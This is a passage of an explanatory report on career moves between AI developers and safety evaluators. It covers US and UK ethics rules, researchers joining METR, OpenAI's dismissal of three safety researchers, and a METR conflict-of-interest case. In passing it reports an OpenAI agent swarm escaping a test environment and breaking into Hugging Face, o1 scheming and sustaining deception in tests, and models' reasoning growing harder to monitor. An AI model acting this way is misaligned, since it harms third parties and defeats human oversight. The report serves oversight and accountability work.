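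By then the US institute may already have stopped publishing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to two White House officials on 26 June, concerned reports that the institute had been directed to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that publication had stopped. It added that officials had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office, and that the institute still had no permanent head.

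The revolving door is therefore a poor explanation for why the American institute isn't publishing, since its evaluators couldn't publish a harsh report even if they wanted to. But the lack of publication may change how the prospect of future jobs affects them. In the formula for the value of toughness, an unpublished harsh finding may bother the developer but can't impress anyone else. The British institute still publishes, and Irving writes that its results on Mythos were widely read. If the formula is roughly right, British evaluators have more to gain from being tough than American ones.

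The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. After the export controls ended, Anthropic promised government partners a large allocation of computing power for testing and research, and said its own staff would work alongside government evaluators during tests. Both offers should improve the tests, but they also make an underfunded institute partly dependent on the company it is testing. The UK institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind raises a similar concern.

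### American rules on leaving for a developer

The main federal criminal laws on such moves are sections 207 and 208 of title 18 of the US Code. Section 207 restricts former officials' contact with the government on an employer's behalf, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job. How long the restriction lasts depends on how closely the person was involved in the matter.

| A former evaluator who joins a developer wants to | Under section 207 |
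|---|---|
| Start the day after leaving | Allowed |
| Advise new colleagues behind the scenes | Allowed, though other laws protect confidential information |
| Argue with the government about a test they worked on | Banned permanently |
| Argue about a test that others ran under their responsibility in their last year | Banned for two years |
| Contact the institute about a different model | Allowed for most staff, but banned for a year for the most senior |

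The permanent ban covers only a "particular matter" involving specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. An agreement to test a named company's model probably counts. It is less clear whether next year's model is a new matter. Under the regulations, the answer depends on whether the facts, issues and parties are the same and how much time has passed. A developer could argue that each release is a separate matter, in which case the ban would in practice expire within months.

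Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied the one-year ban on any contact with a former department. It applies only to staff whose basic pay, before any supplement for living in an expensive city, reaches a threshold of about $197,000 in 2026. The main federal pay scale ends well below that before the supplement, so nearly all ordinary testers are exempt.

Under these rules, Kelly could join Anthropic straight away, but could probably never represent it to the government over the testing agreement she had overseen. Depending on her pay, she might also have had to avoid lobbying the Commerce Department until February 2026. Running a programme that has little to do with the institute would not break either rule.

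Section 208 applies while the official is still in government. It forbids working on a matter that would affect the finances of a company that the official is negotiating a job with or has agreed to join. It also covers the official's own investments, so a researcher who arrives with shares in a developer usually has to sell them or avoid working on that developer's models. The ethics regulations apply earlier, and normally require recusal once the official has sent a company an unsolicited CV.

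Together these laws deal fairly well with explicit job talks and with lobbying afterwards. They do nothing about an evaluator who hasn't contacted anyone but expects to apply next year. Many of the patent examiners Tabakovic and Wollmann studied were in that situation, and they were lenient even with firms that never hired them.

### British rules and their reform

The British business appointment rules are broader than section 207 but have less force. Civil servants must ask permission before taking certain outside jobs, for two years after leaving if they were senior and normally for one year otherwise. Those below the very top grades have to apply only in particular circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer or knew its competitors' commercial secrets. A UK institute researcher who had tested a developer's models would almost certainly need to apply before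 joining it.

The department can approve the job or attach conditions, such as a waiting period, a ban on lobbying or a limit on the work the person does. It could therefore bar a former evaluator from taking part in the developer's dealings with the institute, which section 207 often would not do. But the rules are part of the terms of employment, not criminal law, so the government can do little if someone who has already left ignores a condition.

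In October 2025, the government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which had handled the most senior cases and which critics had long called toothless. The Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment to the civil service, took over the committee's work on senior officials, and the prime minister's ethics adviser took over cases involving ministers. Ministers who seriously break the rules can now lose their severance pay. The reform makes no difference to most institute staff, whose applications still go to their own department.

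No published decision under these rules concerns a researcher leaving the UK institute for a developer, but departments publish decisions only about senior staff, so others may have applied. The closest published case is Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The committee let him take both roles on condition that he did not lobby the government on their behalf for two years after leaving office, and he said he would give the pay to charity. An evaluator would know less than a former prime minister about government policy but much more about how the institute tests models, so a ban on lobbying alone would not address the main risk.

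### Should the institutes let their staff go?

One argument for allowing these moves is that they make recruitment easier. Developers employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, and most of them would hesitate to take a government job that shut them out of their own industry afterwards. The British institute recruited its senior technical staff partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it probably could not have hired people like Irving as quickly under a strict ban. People who return to a developer may also bring a better understanding of government testing.

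Excluding recruits because they have worked for a developer has caused problems at the US institute. It rejected Burns as director because his last employer was Anthropic, lost his successor within about three months and then had no permanent head. Burns might not have lasted either, given the poor relations between the White House and Anthropic. But few people have the technical knowledge for the job and have never worked for a developer.

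The argument against the moves is that they can cause problems even if nobody does a developer a favour, because the institutes are small and deal with only a handful of companies. One departing evaluator can take a good part of an institute's knowledge of how to catch a particular kind of failure, and the developer that hires that person learns which tests to expect. The colleagues who remain may start to see the developer as their own next employer, especially if the people they most admire went there.

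No study has linked an institute employee's findings to a later job, so there is no direct evidence that the moves have made either institute lenient or tough. Such a study would be difficult because evaluators work in teams, the US findings are secret, and too few people may have left for developers to use the methods that worked on a million patent applications.

The institutes could publish an annual report of which developers their former technical staff had joined and which models those people had tested. American rating agencies already have to report similar moves by their analysts. The reports would cost very little and wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job. They would reduce privacy somewhat, since it is easy to work out who left a team of a dozen people, and an institute would have to warn recruits of this before they joined.

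## Researchers who moved between developers and nonprofit evaluators

The nonprofit evaluators are much smaller than the British institute, so one person's move matters more to them. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, lists 25 technical staff on its website, not counting its leadership. It is funded mainly by donations. It has never taken funding from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, so a researcher who leaves METR for one of those developers can't donate to it while working there.

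### Three researchers who chose METR

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025 and now works at METR. In December 2025, WIRED reported that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. WIRED relied on people familiar with the message, so its account is less direct than the explanations that two later arrivals published themselves.

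Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. He did not single out Anthropic, although he thought it was partly luck that the company hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He chose METR because he thought outsiders can't see what happens inside developers, so a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted to change companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible.

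Josh Engels left Google DeepMind the same month. He had worked on its AGI Safety and Alignment team, where his job included alignment stress testing, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile on the research training programme's site. In a post on X, Engels wrote that he had enjoyed the job but thought the risks of advanced AI had become too high. He called the chance of AI causing immense harm within five years frightening, but gave no number. He planned to study what makes models misaligned and whether existing safeguards are good enough. He had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

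The rejected offers are better evidence of motive than anyone's stated reasons, because people who leave a company publicly have an incentive to describe their motives flatteringly. Engels had job offers from two developers and accepted neither, so the pay gain in the formula for the value of toughness was evidently not decisive for him, at least in 2026. It could still matter to a younger colleague who has never worked at a developer and has no savings.

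These recruits may have the opposite bias. Benton wrote that developers would soon expose society to "an unprecedented level of risk", and a company that disliked a METR report could quote this to argue that he had made up his mind. But he also knows how Anthropic's safety team works, and he wrote that many of his former colleagues there were terrified by the systems they were building. If that is right, alarm about AI is a poor way to tell a hostile evaluator from a typical safety researcher.

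A recruit who keeps shares in a former employer has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Benton didn't say in his post whether he kept any. METR's policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

### Researchers who left for developers

Moves out of METR are harder to trace. METR's web page on Josh Clymer, who studied how AI systems could cause catastrophes, records that he no longer works there but not where he went. Anyone counting moves to developers has to fill such gaps from LinkedIn and other social media, and will miss some moves.

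One METR researcher left for OpenAI after about 1.7 years. The researcher wanted to find out whether AI systems would soon be able to speed up their own development, and to tell the world. They thought this would be easier from inside OpenAI, but still recommended METR over OpenAI or Anthropic to the average research engineer.

If that was the main reason, OpenAI offered information, which neither the rent-seeking nor the human-capital hypothesis is about. It also suggests an unexpected benefit of embedded evaluators. If METR's staff could see a developer's internal research while working for METR, fewer would need to change jobs to study it.

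The best-documented move from Apollo Research is that of Mikita Balesni, a founding member in 2023 who later joined OpenAI. At Apollo he co-wrote *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024), which found that OpenAI's o1 model sometimes pursued its goals deceptively in tests and usually kept up the deception when questioned. This unflattering result did not stop OpenAI from hiring him. It is only one case, but the human-capital hypothesis predicts moves like it, because the paper was public and showed what he could do.

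At OpenAI he worked with two people who had come from the UK institute. Jasmine Wang had interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic and then on AI control at the institute. Before they joined OpenAI, the three had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. At OpenAI, Korbak later investigated why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in the company's newest models.

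### OpenAI dismisses three former evaluators

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's side of the investigation. METR published its report in late August. About five weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

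Press reports and an open letter indicate that OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni between about 28 September and 1 October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) appeared the next day. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, published on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week". Some accounts date the dismissals to 9 October, which is when OpenAI defended them in a post on X.

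| | Earlier work for an evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Explanation of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | UK institute | Monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR |
| Jasmine Wang | UK institute | Helped lead work on safety cases | OpenAI told her it was her access to an executive's email |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | Alignment evaluations and monitoring | He believes it was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests |

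In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. In a post on 9 October, it described a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

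Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a conversation that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He has no written explanation. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

Wang's case seems to have been unrelated to METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues wrote that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

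Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The three researchers said he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the story had damaged their efforts because they were trying to negotiate limits on the kind of model it described.

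The evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI fired three people for talking to METR. Only Korbak reports being told anything like that, and he says he was told the problem was how he communicated. OpenAI has not linked any of the dismissals to METR.

The main factual dispute is whether clear rules existed. OpenAI referred to established procedures, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had general rules on confidential information but none on what to tell an outside investigator during an inquiry. An employee could then easily break a general rule while doing the job properly. Outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published its findings. Companies rarely publish details of dismissals, so its silence is weak evidence for either side.

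The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was one of the four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company in November.

### Did they keep an evaluator's habits?

These three are some evidence against the idea that evaluators usually become loyal and quiet after joining a developer. In their letter, they urged OpenAI to let outside auditors in, as its chief executive had promised in September. They also wrote that developers should not go ahead with changes that make their models harder to monitor.

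People who have just lost their jobs have less reason to be discreet, though, so what they did beforehand is more informative. Balesni had been seeking limits that would also apply to his own employer, and Korbak had been giving outside investigators information about one of OpenAI's worst failures. These descriptions come from the researchers themselves, but OpenAI's complaint that they shared sensitive information too freely hardly suggests that they had become too attached to the company.

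This counts against a simple version of capture in which the job changes a person's loyalties. It is much weaker evidence about the rent-seeking hypothesis, which concerns what evaluators do before they are hired. An evaluator could go easy on a developer to get a job, then start objecting once hired. There is also selection bias, because these three are well known for falling out with their employer, and a former evaluator who joined a developer and never objected would not have made the news.

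A former evaluator who stays on good terms with outside evaluators is both their best contact and the person best placed to influence them, even unintentionally. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication with METR was essential to building trust. Trust helps investigators get documents quickly, but it may also make them slower to doubt what their contact says.

Evaluators who hope to work for OpenAI will presumably have followed the story. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a company can reward leniency without ever discussing it, because later experts see whom it hires. They can see whom it dismisses too. What they learn from this depends on how they explain it:

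- If they conclude that safety jobs at OpenAI are insecure for everyone, such jobs become less attractive. Suppose a job would pay an evaluator $200,000 a year more than their current one. If they expect it to last two years instead of five, the total gain falls from $1 million to $400,000. That weakens the reason to please OpenAI and the reason to impress it by the same proportion.
- If they conclude that OpenAI punishes people for being open with outsiders, the gain falls mainly for evaluators who intend to be open. The others have a reason to look discreet before they apply, which could mean keeping a finding out of a report.
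- If they believe OpenAI's account, they should simply be careful with confidential documents, which an embedded evaluator has to be anyway.

Wang favours the second explanation. Forlini quotes her warning people still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raise concerns or "work closely with outside safety groups". The effect on evaluators depends more on what they believe than on what happened, and with so little detail available they can believe the worst. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on how its staff may work with outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked for such rules.

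### Do developers drain the pool of independent researchers?

The revolving door could weaken evaluation even if nobody ever slanted a report, because developers might hire the best evaluators. Part of the attraction is a pay gap like the one at the government institutes. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes researchers who want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Some also worry that AI will soon do much of their work, so they want to sell their expertise while it still pays well. They also want computing power and influence over what gets built, and a nonprofit can offer little of either.

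If five of METR's 25 technical staff left for developers in one year, METR would probably lose more than a fifth of its experience, since developers presumably want the most capable people. The public would also lose researchers who can publish worrying results about any company's model. A researcher who moved to OpenAI, for example, would need permission to publish such a result about OpenAI's models.

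Researchers also move from developers to evaluators. Benton and Engels announced their moves to METR within days of each other, and International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) described them as part of a wider run of departures. Two arrivals are 8% of METR's technical staff of 25, and they brought knowledge that METR could hardly have produced itself. But both said they moved because they were alarmed by the risks, and an evaluator can't rely on that to bring in new staff every year.

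METR's defenders also argue that the pool of researchers isn't fixed. They point out that few of METR's earlier technical staff had worked full-time in technical safety research before they arrived, so it was training new people more than competing for existing ones. Critics answer that many of them had been around the field for years and would probably have done related work elsewhere. Both sides seem to agree that Anthropic has hired far more of the experienced researchers than METR has.

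A capable engineer hired as a replacement can learn to run an existing test in a few months, but learning which of a developer's assurances to doubt takes much longer, and a departing expert can't simply write that down for a successor.

Researchers who leave for a developer may also do more good there, because a developer can change a model before release, while an evaluator can only report on it. Whether that outweighs the loss to the evaluator depends partly on how easily developers can adopt researchers' ideas without hiring them. Since the UK institute began its work on AI control, OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed monitors that check what their models have done, according to *Reflections on AISI*. The institute may not have caused this, and some of the expertise reached developers through hiring, as Korbak's move shows. Still, if developers can adopt a method from published research,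 they don't need to hire everyone who works on it.

The drain argument seems strongest for a few senior people and fairly weak for the rest. It also overlaps with a worry that evaluators who change jobs could leak secrets. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. An evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic would have information that might interest OpenAI, and might later interview for a job there. Developers have their own interest in preventing such leaks, so they may press for restrictions on evaluators' later jobs even if the public never does.

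### How many moves would a study need?

Nobody can yet test the two hypotheses on AI evaluators in the way that researchers tested them on lawyers or patent examiners. Suppose a study asked whether each evaluator's latest report contained a serious warning, and compared evaluators who later joined developers with those who stayed. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

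where p is the share of reports that contain a warning and d is the difference the study hopes to detect. The 16 reflects two conventional choices. The study should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and it should have an 80% chance, known as its power, of detecting a real one. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The square of their sum is 7.84, and doubling it, because both groups are subject to chance, gives about 16.

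If half of all reports contain a warning and the difference is 7 percentage points, then

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.07² ≈ 816

or about 800 without the rounding. Seven points is a realistic target. It is close to the 7.4-point difference that deHaan and colleagues found in charges against chief executives, and a little below the leniency that patent examiners showed to future employers.

Kelly, Korbak, Wang, Balesni and the METR researcher who joined OpenAI make five known moves from evaluators or institutes to developers. The true number is certainly higher, but even ten times as many would be only 50. Turning the formula round gives the smallest difference that a study could reliably detect:

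| People in each group | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 63 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 200 | 14 points |
| 816 | 7 points |

The first row is very approximate, because the formula works badly for small groups. With 50 people in each group, warnings would have to appear in about 64% of one group's reports and 36% of the other's for the study to reliably detect a difference. It would probably miss a smaller bias, which could still do a lot of harm. A developer might cite a finding of no significant difference as reassurance, but it would provide very little.

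Even with an unlimited number of people who stayed, the study would need about 400 people who had left. At ten moves a year, reaching that number would take 40 years.

Counting several judgements by each evaluator would help more, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements by

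1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of judgements per person and r is the correlation between them. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The study would then need about 2,370 judgements in each group, which is still 118 evaluators.

A better design would compare how each evaluator treated a future employer with how the same person treated other developers, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent examiners. An evaluator who is strict with everyone would no longer distort the result, so the study could use a smaller sample. But researchers would need to know who made each judgement, and teams usually write METR's reports on companies.

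## An evaluator in job talks with the company under assessment

METR has disclosed that a member of the team that assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026 had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. This is one case, and data on hundreds of evaluators who changed jobs may be decades away.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute,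 headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had better access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

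Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends a good deal on the method.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
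| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of one that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into a single score. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

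Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

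### What the job offer could have affected

Because the evaluator had a conflict of interest, METR had a colleague without one review the evaluator's work, according to Bot Mutiny, and it disclosed both the job offer and the review. Bak-Coleman says the evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job while evaluating the company. Neither account gives the date of the offer or identifies which parts of the assessment the evaluator worked on.

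Those details matter because the team was so small. If the person worked on the assessment full-time, they did 40% of the work, but if they joined for a week to check some statistics, the offer hardly matters.

A bias could easily have gone unnoticed. Different ways of analysing the index gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. An analyst who wanted a lower or higher figure could have picked a method that produced it and defended every step.

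A second reader is a reasonable precaution against this, since they can ask why the analyst chose one method over another. This check also happens earlier than the look-back reviews at rating agencies, which begin after an analyst has left and the rating is public. But the second reader works from what the analyst produced, so they can't easily spot an interview question the analyst decided not to ask or a redaction the analyst decided not to contest.

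US federal law is stricter, since an official in job talks with a company must stop working on matters that affect the company's finances. METR could have applied the same rule, but if it had replaced someone midway through an eleven-week assessment, it would have lost knowledge that a newcomer might not have had time to acquire.

### An unflattering result

The results were awkward for Anthropic, whose public risk report in August had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than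 "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey.

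The November result is a single report, so it can't show whether the job offer harmed the evaluation, encouraged rigour, or had no effect. A lenient evaluator might have softened a report that would otherwise have been harsher, and one eager to impress the company might have sharpened it. An honest evaluator with no interest in the job could also have written the same report. To tell these cases apart, you would need to know what the team would have written without the offer.

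Some invented numbers show how little a single result can tell you. Suppose an evaluator trying to please the developer would still produce an unflattering report 50% of the time, because the facts are sometimes too clear to avoid. One trying to impress it would do so 70% of the time. If you began by thinking the two equally likely, then after seeing one unflattering report the chance that the evaluator was trying to impress is

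0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58

That is only a small change from 50%, and it assumes the evaluator wrote the report alone. But a team wrote it, and the member who was offered the job turned it down, which suggests they didn't want it very much.

It is unclear which estimate Anthropic would have preferred. A high one made the August statement look too cautious, but it also supported the argument Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down. Bak-Coleman calls the work a "pre-IPO assessment", and prospective investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. Silence about the redactions, by contrast, would clearly have suited the company.

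### Three voluntary rules and one job offer

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to Bak-Coleman, the question about employment is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". METR answered "No" in the Anthropic assessment. That was correct, because discussing a job with a company isn't the same as working for it.

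The same section of AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. A job offer is surely one, and METR disclosed it. But the checklist has no question about job offers, so a less careful evaluator could answer every specific question truthfully without mentioning one.

METR's own conflict policy is broader. Its "reasonable person" test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, covers job offers, old friendships and anything else that might make an outsider trust the assessment much less. But METR's staff have to judge how an outsider would react, and people who work in a field where knowing someone at Anthropic is common may find such ties less worrying than a stranger would.

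Apollo Research has a firmer rule that applies in fewer cases. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it commits to recusing anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. Shares obviously count, and a salary offer probably should too, but the published norms don't mention job offers. They give only some details of Apollo's internal policy, so the full version may cover them.

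Suppose an evaluator who earns $200,000 spends eleven weeks assessing a developer. In week 4 the evaluator starts hoping for a job there. In week 5 they discuss one with a manager, and in week 6 they receive an offer of $400,000 plus shares, which they decline in week 8.

| Stage | AEF-1's employment question | METR's policy | Apollo's recusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4: hopes for a job | Misses it | Covers it only if the evaluator mentions it | Probably misses it |
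| Week 5: discusses a job | Misses it | Covers it | Unclear |
| Week 6: has an offer | Misses it | Covers it | Probably covers it |
| Week 8: has declined | Misses it | Still covers the earlier conflict | Probably no longer applies |
| If the evaluator instead accepts, but starts after publication | Misses it | Covers it | Very probably covers it |

METR's policy is best at detecting the problem, but it lets METR choose any response from adding a second reader to removing the evaluator. Apollo's rule removes the evaluator as soon as it applies. By then the evaluator has spent two weeks hoping for the job, so somebody should also check the work from those weeks. The two approaches would work better together, with the evaluator leaving the assessment when job talks begin and somebody reviewing all the work they had already done.

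Automatic recusal would let a developer get a troublesome evaluator off the assessment by making an unsolicited offer, even if the evaluator had no wish to leave. The developer could instead promise not to recruit anyone on the team until the report was out. The promise would have to be narrow, because agreements not to hire can break competition law, but it would prevent the offer in week 6. None of these rules can do much about the hope in week 4.

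### Bak-Coleman's two critiques

Bak-Coleman published the first critique on 28 November 2026, after the Forum released an open letter on embedded evaluation that called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He argued that the Forum's own members often aren't. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up organisations to evaluate those companies, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight. Hedley had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and had directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which also funds METR.

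He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would probably be suspicious, and he is right that putting a charity between an investor and an evaluator doesn't remove the connection. But that doesn't mean the donors want lenient reports. Some people fund AI safety work because they think the companies are dangerous, and that could bias an evaluator toward harsh reports.

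People involved with the Forum then contacted Bak-Coleman and referred him to AEF-1. This is the only reply he describes, and it didn't persuade him. In his second critique, published on 3 December, he goes through the standard looking for gaps.

He finds it odd that AEF-1 has no look-back period for past jobs. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of what AEF-1 misses as a result:

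- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people later co-wrote a report by Transluce, another evaluator, that assessed OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI. His earlier job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

Cunningham had left OpenAI about five months before the assessment began. He reportedly had misgivings about the company, so any bias could have been against it. Readers would want to know about his old job either way. Adding a question about the past four years would produce many disclosures in such a small field, but it wouldn't stop anyone from working on an evaluation.

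AEF-1 also bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models and is assessing OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the arrangement. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the policy of two American heart associations, which lets an expert with ties to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The same rule would be a sensible compromise for an evaluator with a job offer, because the team would keep the person's knowledge without giving them a say in the conclusions.

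These gaps are real, and one more question would easily fix the one about job offers. Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but none of his three employment examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding. His account of the Anthropic case also leaves out that the evaluator declined the offer and that a colleague reviewed the work.

### Who controls what embedded evaluators publish

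Embedded evaluators meet potential employers every day, and they publish on terms the developer has agreed to. On 15 October, two weeks before the acceleration assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

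Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms of several of these agreements. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

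Developers' powers over publication have varied widely, even within a few months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic block its publication altogether.

| METR or Apollo's work | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw from the exercise silently |
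| METR's misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it (Anthropic did neither) |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but not veto publication |
| Apollo's embedded team at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

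OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement of the agreements. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's remark over lunch may be the first sign of a problem, so this rule gives OpenAI some control over one of the main benefits of working on site.

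A developer can also offer to buy an entire evaluator. Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Recusing one researcher doesn't remove the conflict of interest when the evaluator's owners would profit from the sale.

### METR's account of its working relationships

The clearest admission that an AI evaluator has been gentle with developers is about the evaluator's need to stay on good terms with them, not about anyone's job prospects. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in February and March 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR wrote that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions during it.

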